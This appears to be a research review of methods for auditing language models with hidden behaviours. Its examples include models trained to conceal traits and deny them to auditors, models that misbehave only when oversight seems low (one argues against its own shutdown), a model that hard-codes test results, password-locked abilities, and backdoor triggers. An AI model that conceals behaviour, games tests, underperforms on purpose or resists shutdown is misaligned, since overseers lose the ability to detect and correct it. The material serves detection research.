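Many of the resulting models confessed when asked directly, so the researchers added a second stage of training. They used an automated attacker to extract confessions and had another model rewrite the replies to remove them. They then trained some models on the rewritten replies with supervised finetuning, and others with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as negative examples. Both groups also trained on 1,000 conversations demonstrating the behaviour, to preserve it. KTO suppressed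 confessions more effectively. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

All of the models received a system prompt naming PRISM-4 during the audits. For models trained on documents, that name connects the model to the character whose behaviour the documents describe, so an audit with an empty system prompt might find less.

The first KTO models also had an unplanned formatting trait. They sometimes wrote the user's next message after finishing their own reply. A data error caused this by replacing the assistant's reply with a user's message in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs. Invented user messages appeared in 20.3% of 11,060 audit transcripts, nearly all from KTO models. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The trait was close to constant, and ordinary conversations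 revealed it even though the auditors were looking for something else.

### Tools that helped an auditing agent

The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model, set system prompts and use at most one additional tool or set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model with each of 13 tool configurations, including one with chat alone.

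Some of the tools use nearly neutral inputs. In text completion, the model continues a piece of text without a chat template. In user sampling, it writes the user's message, as in Magpie. In prefilling, it begins its reply with words the agent chose. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and collects the results.

Other tools read activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in words. The researchers also used the logit lens and two kinds of steering.

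The scaffolded tools worked best overall. The table shows how often the agent identified one behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, in a model trained on documents and then given supervised finetuning to hide it.

| Tool | Successful audits out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

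These figures probably overstate how well the tools work, because this model was one of 12 the researchers used to develop them. The model that praised Anthropic researchers was not among the 12, so it is a fairer test. The agent rarely identified that model's behaviour with chat alone, and none of the tools that read activations helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on transcripts.

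User sampling helped because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. Finetuning had raised q in the earlier formula. The transcript result is more surprising, because the developers had taught that model the behaviour by training it only on the assistant's messages. It had still learned who its users were, much as Llama 3 had apparently learned to write instructions. The inputs were not entirely neutral, though, since the second model supplied varied system prompts and sometimes an earlier exchange.

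The agent did not always guess correctly when it had useful evidence. For the model that hard-coded test results, the sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Steering models towards honesty reduced the success rate by 11 percentage points in the table's category, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. A stronger agent might do better in some of these cases.

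Allowing ten guesses also makes some behaviours easier to identify than others. An agent that guesses flattery for every model would succeed on the flattery model without any evidence. Auditing the original Llama model would show how often agents make such guesses.

### The effect of the training method

The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and then with supervised finetuning, but in only 22.2% of audits of models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On these harder models, nine of the 12 additional tool configurations did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

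One likely reason is that the documents describe the behaviour in words that the model can later reproduce, while transcripts only demonstrate it. Text completion worked particularly well on models trained on documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that it matches the format of that training. Much of the evidence for activation offsets and Contrastive Decoding Diffing comes from models trained on synthetic documents, so those methods may do worse on a trait that a model learned from examples.

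AuditBench does not settle this, because the agent had no tool for comparing a model with its base. The agent's steering vectors came from comparing prompts or replies within a single model. The researchers used model diffing only to check three of the corrected KTO models for side effects, and found invented facts about PRISM-4, irrelevant tangents and an occasional inappropriate word.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two comparisons of this kind on AuditBench. One keeps only the strongest direction in each weight difference, and the other amplifies differences in logits to bring out tokens that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The paper reports that behavioural changes are concentrated in a small part of the weight difference. For rare differences, *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* proposes giving an agent two models and letting it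 write prompts that might separate them. The agent can keep changing the situation until the models behave differently, rather than relying on neutral inputs.

### Misalignment under low oversight

A model can also misbehave only in contexts that resemble its training. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five such versions of Qwen3 8B, each of which misbehaved when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. One version omitted obvious dangers from its advice, and another argued against its own shutdown. The others endorsed faulty reasoning, left tasks unfinished or recommended harmful quick fixes.

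These behaviours appeared only when two conditions were met. For example, one model omitted dangers only when the request involved a danger and oversight was low. The researchers also trained all five models to behave well with no system prompt or with a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant," which are the settings auditors commonly use for neutral tests.

For each behaviour, the researchers trained a control model that always answered properly. They tried ten ways to make the models reveal the behaviour. Five put words at the start of the reply, and five asked the model to speak as someone other than an assistant. Across 100 replies per method and model, the misaligned models and their controls showed the behaviours at indistinguishable rates.

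A greeting would be even less likely to distinguish them, because it draws out hidden behaviour less than these ten methods do. But the result covers only generated text. Comparing probabilities or activations with those of the original Qwen model might still reveal a trace.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

Kane and colleagues instead tested how easily each model could learn to misbehave in ordinary contexts. In limited-parameter finetuning, the auditor trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small change to show it more widely, while a model without it would have to learn it from scratch.

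The auditor scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts, then divides by the score after training all the weights:

R = score with fraction p / score with all weights.

Suppose one model scores 60 after training 5% of its weights and 80 after training all of them, while a control scores 20 and 80. Dividing the first score by the second gives an R of 0.75 for the first model and 0.25 for the control, which suggests that the first model already had the behaviour. The percentage of weights trained matters because neither model learns the behaviour if it is too low, and both learn it if all the weights are trained.

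The researchers trained 5% of the weights, using 450 examples of each behaviour and no system prompt indicating low oversight. Each misaligned model then showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. The misaligned models had already learned from about 7,200 examples and the controls from about 3,600, so the amount of earlier training might explain some of the difference. A second test makes this less likely. When the researchers trained every misaligned model on all five behaviours, four of the five models came close to the full finetuning result on their own behaviour but not on the others. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished.

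The examples do not have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. When the researchers tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B, they used 200 examples of a related behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, these examples dismissed safety checks and favoured deploying powerful AI quickly. The method separated all seven models from the original Qwen3 14B, most clearly when it trained 10% to 20% of the weights. But the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviours clearly. They also had no control model finetuned on similar subjects without the behaviour, so some of the separation may reflect familiarity with the subject.

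Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it get angry at users or recommend hard drugs. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This is good evidence that the method can find a real hidden tendency, although the three behaviours may also differ in how hard they are to learn.

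The results for distress in Gemma 3 27B are less consistent. With the same distress examples, Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the weights to match full finetuning in a comparison with Qwen and OLMo, but 5% was enough in a comparison with two other behaviours. Gemma's general manner may also make distress easy to learn, since Maiya and colleagues found that a smaller Gemma model already favoured excitable and anxious traits.

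Limited-parameter finetuning has no established false positive or false negative rate, and the researchers did not compare it with other auditing methods in a realistic audit. It requires examples of the suspected trait, whereas testing with neutral inputs requires no guess about the trait. An auditor can use it without knowing which situations bring out the trait, but after finding the trait still has to discover when the model would show it.

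### Triggered traits on ordinary text

A backdoor that works as intended doesn't change what a model writes without the trigger. Training the backdoor in may still affect probabilities and activations on trigger-free text, as the traces of "hate" and whales showed. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on five backdoors, including one that made the model give a negative view of a particular person. On the standard versions, Diff Mining did as well as any other method, although it used only ordinary text.

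Comparing weights requires no input text. Subtracting the base model's weights from the finetuned model's gives a matrix for each part of the network, and standard linear algebra finds the directions in which that matrix has the strongest effect. Decoding these directions with the refined Jacobian lens produced a word naming the backdoor among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 tests. An attacker can train a backdoor to evade either kind of comparison, and no single method resisted every attempt at evasion.

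The weight comparison can also point to the trigger, but this is weak evidence of a backdoor. The trigger ranked just as high in control models trained on it with normal answers. The comparison showed that a model had learned to recognise a string, but not whether the string changed the model's behaviour.

Prompts close to a hidden behavior's trigger may reveal more than neutral text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a harmless model to match a suspect model's activations and then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. The differences are larger on prompts related to the trigger, so the auditor still has to include such prompts in the search.

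### Diff Interpretation Tuning

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own finetuning. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses a LoRA adapter that an auditor adds to a finetuned model. When the auditor then asks "What topic were you trained on?", the model should name the topic.

To train the adapter, the researchers first finetuned thousands of copies of a model. Each copy learned to mention a topic, such as American basketball, only when the user's message began with a "SEP code" that started with three particular digits. The researchers then chose the adapter A to minimise

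−(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | question; Mᵢ + A),

where Mᵢ is a finetuned copy, yᵢ is its hidden topic and n is the number of copies. The copies stay fixed, so the adapter has to learn a general way of turning a change in weights into an answer.

They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. For comparison, they asked each test model 20 ordinary questions, with and without the trigger, and had another model guess the topic from the answers. A grader scored each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic.

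| Model | 20 questions, no trigger | 20 questions, with trigger | Diff Interpretation Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.12 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.38 | 4.73 | 4.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.82 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.46 | 4.62 | 4.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.55 | 4.62 | 4.82 |

Without the trigger, ordinary questions usually revealed very little. The backdoors sometimes leaked, though, and for Qwen3 1.7B, 25% of the guesses scored at least 4. On three of the five models, the adapter did about as well as an auditor who knew the trigger.

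The adapter also worked with a trigger absent from its training, an invisible character placed somewhere in the message. On Qwen3 4B it scored 4.58, compared with 2.31 for ordinary questions. After full finetuning, its score was only 2.75 on Qwen3 4B but 4.58 on Gemma 3 4B.

The method can also recover a subject that isn't hidden. In a second experiment, each copy of the model was finetuned on 100 stories about one invented news event, and a separate adapter was used to generate the headline. These headlines scored 4.22 on Qwen3 4B. Summaries of a story that the finetuned model wrote on request scored 3.65, so most of this information was available without the adapter.

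Each adapter works only on the kind of training its examples covered. The adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the hidden-topic models, both close to the minimum of 1, so an auditor would need to know roughly what kind of trait to expect. Building the training set for Qwen3 4B took about 38 hours on one high-end GPU, based on the reported 29 seconds per copy. All 100 test models had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show whether the hidden-topic adapter would report one for a model without one.

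When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right for any of the five models.

### Why no detector can be complete

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder in principle than finding the behaviour it activates. They compare a backdoor to a short program that applies a cryptographic hash function to its input and outputs "yes" only if the result equals a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can output "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so requires guessing, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse such a function.

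If the right input were 20 random lower-case letters, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and testing them all at a billion per second would take hundreds of billions of years. An auditor who could only submit inputs could not, in practice, distinguish the program from one that always answers "no".

The example concerns finding a trigger, but Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors themselves can in principle be undetectable, so no detector can catch every backdoor. Ordinary finetuning does not necessarily produce such backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger often activates a backdoor, whereas a hash function treats an almost correct input like any other wrong one. This limit on detection therefore matters most when an attacker has designed a backdoor to resist it, and it gives little reason to think that traits a developer has trained in by accident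 are undetectable.

### Abilities

Neutral inputs are even less suited to finding abilities, because they contain no task. For example, GPT-OSS's avoidance of law did not reveal how much law it knew. Activation offsets have a similar problem, because they gave almost no sign of the specialised skills of models finetuned to interpret images.

Testing an ability directly can also fail if the model deliberately does badly. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing exercise in which access to text alone was not enough to identify models that did this. Further training can help reveal hidden abilities. Kane and colleagues cite a 2024 study of models that showed certain abilities only when given a password. After a small amount of finetuning, the models showed those abilities without the password.

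The table gives one result for each kind of trait and each way of looking for it. The text results come from neutral or ordinary prompts, except for the situational trait, where they come from prompts meant to draw out the behaviour.

| Trait | Text | Comparison with the base model on unrelated text | Weights or further finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Maiya and colleagues identified trained personas from replies to "Tell me more" | Minder and colleagues' agent named the broad objective of 82% of narrow finetunes from offsets alone | Goel and colleagues' news adapter scored 4.22 out of 5 |
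| Situational | Kane and colleagues' misaligned models looked the same as their controls | Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of 52 biases | Limited-parameter finetuning separated all five misaligned models from their controls |
| Triggered | Guesses from 20 ordinary answers scored 1.38 out of 5 on Qwen3 4B | Petrowitsch and colleagues found a whale word ranked second | Diff Interpretation Tuning scored 4.76 out of 5 on Qwen3 4B |
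| Ability | GPT-OSS rarely wrote about law, which did not show that it lacked legal skill | Models trained to interpret images produced almost no related tokens | A little finetuning revealed abilities that had required a password |
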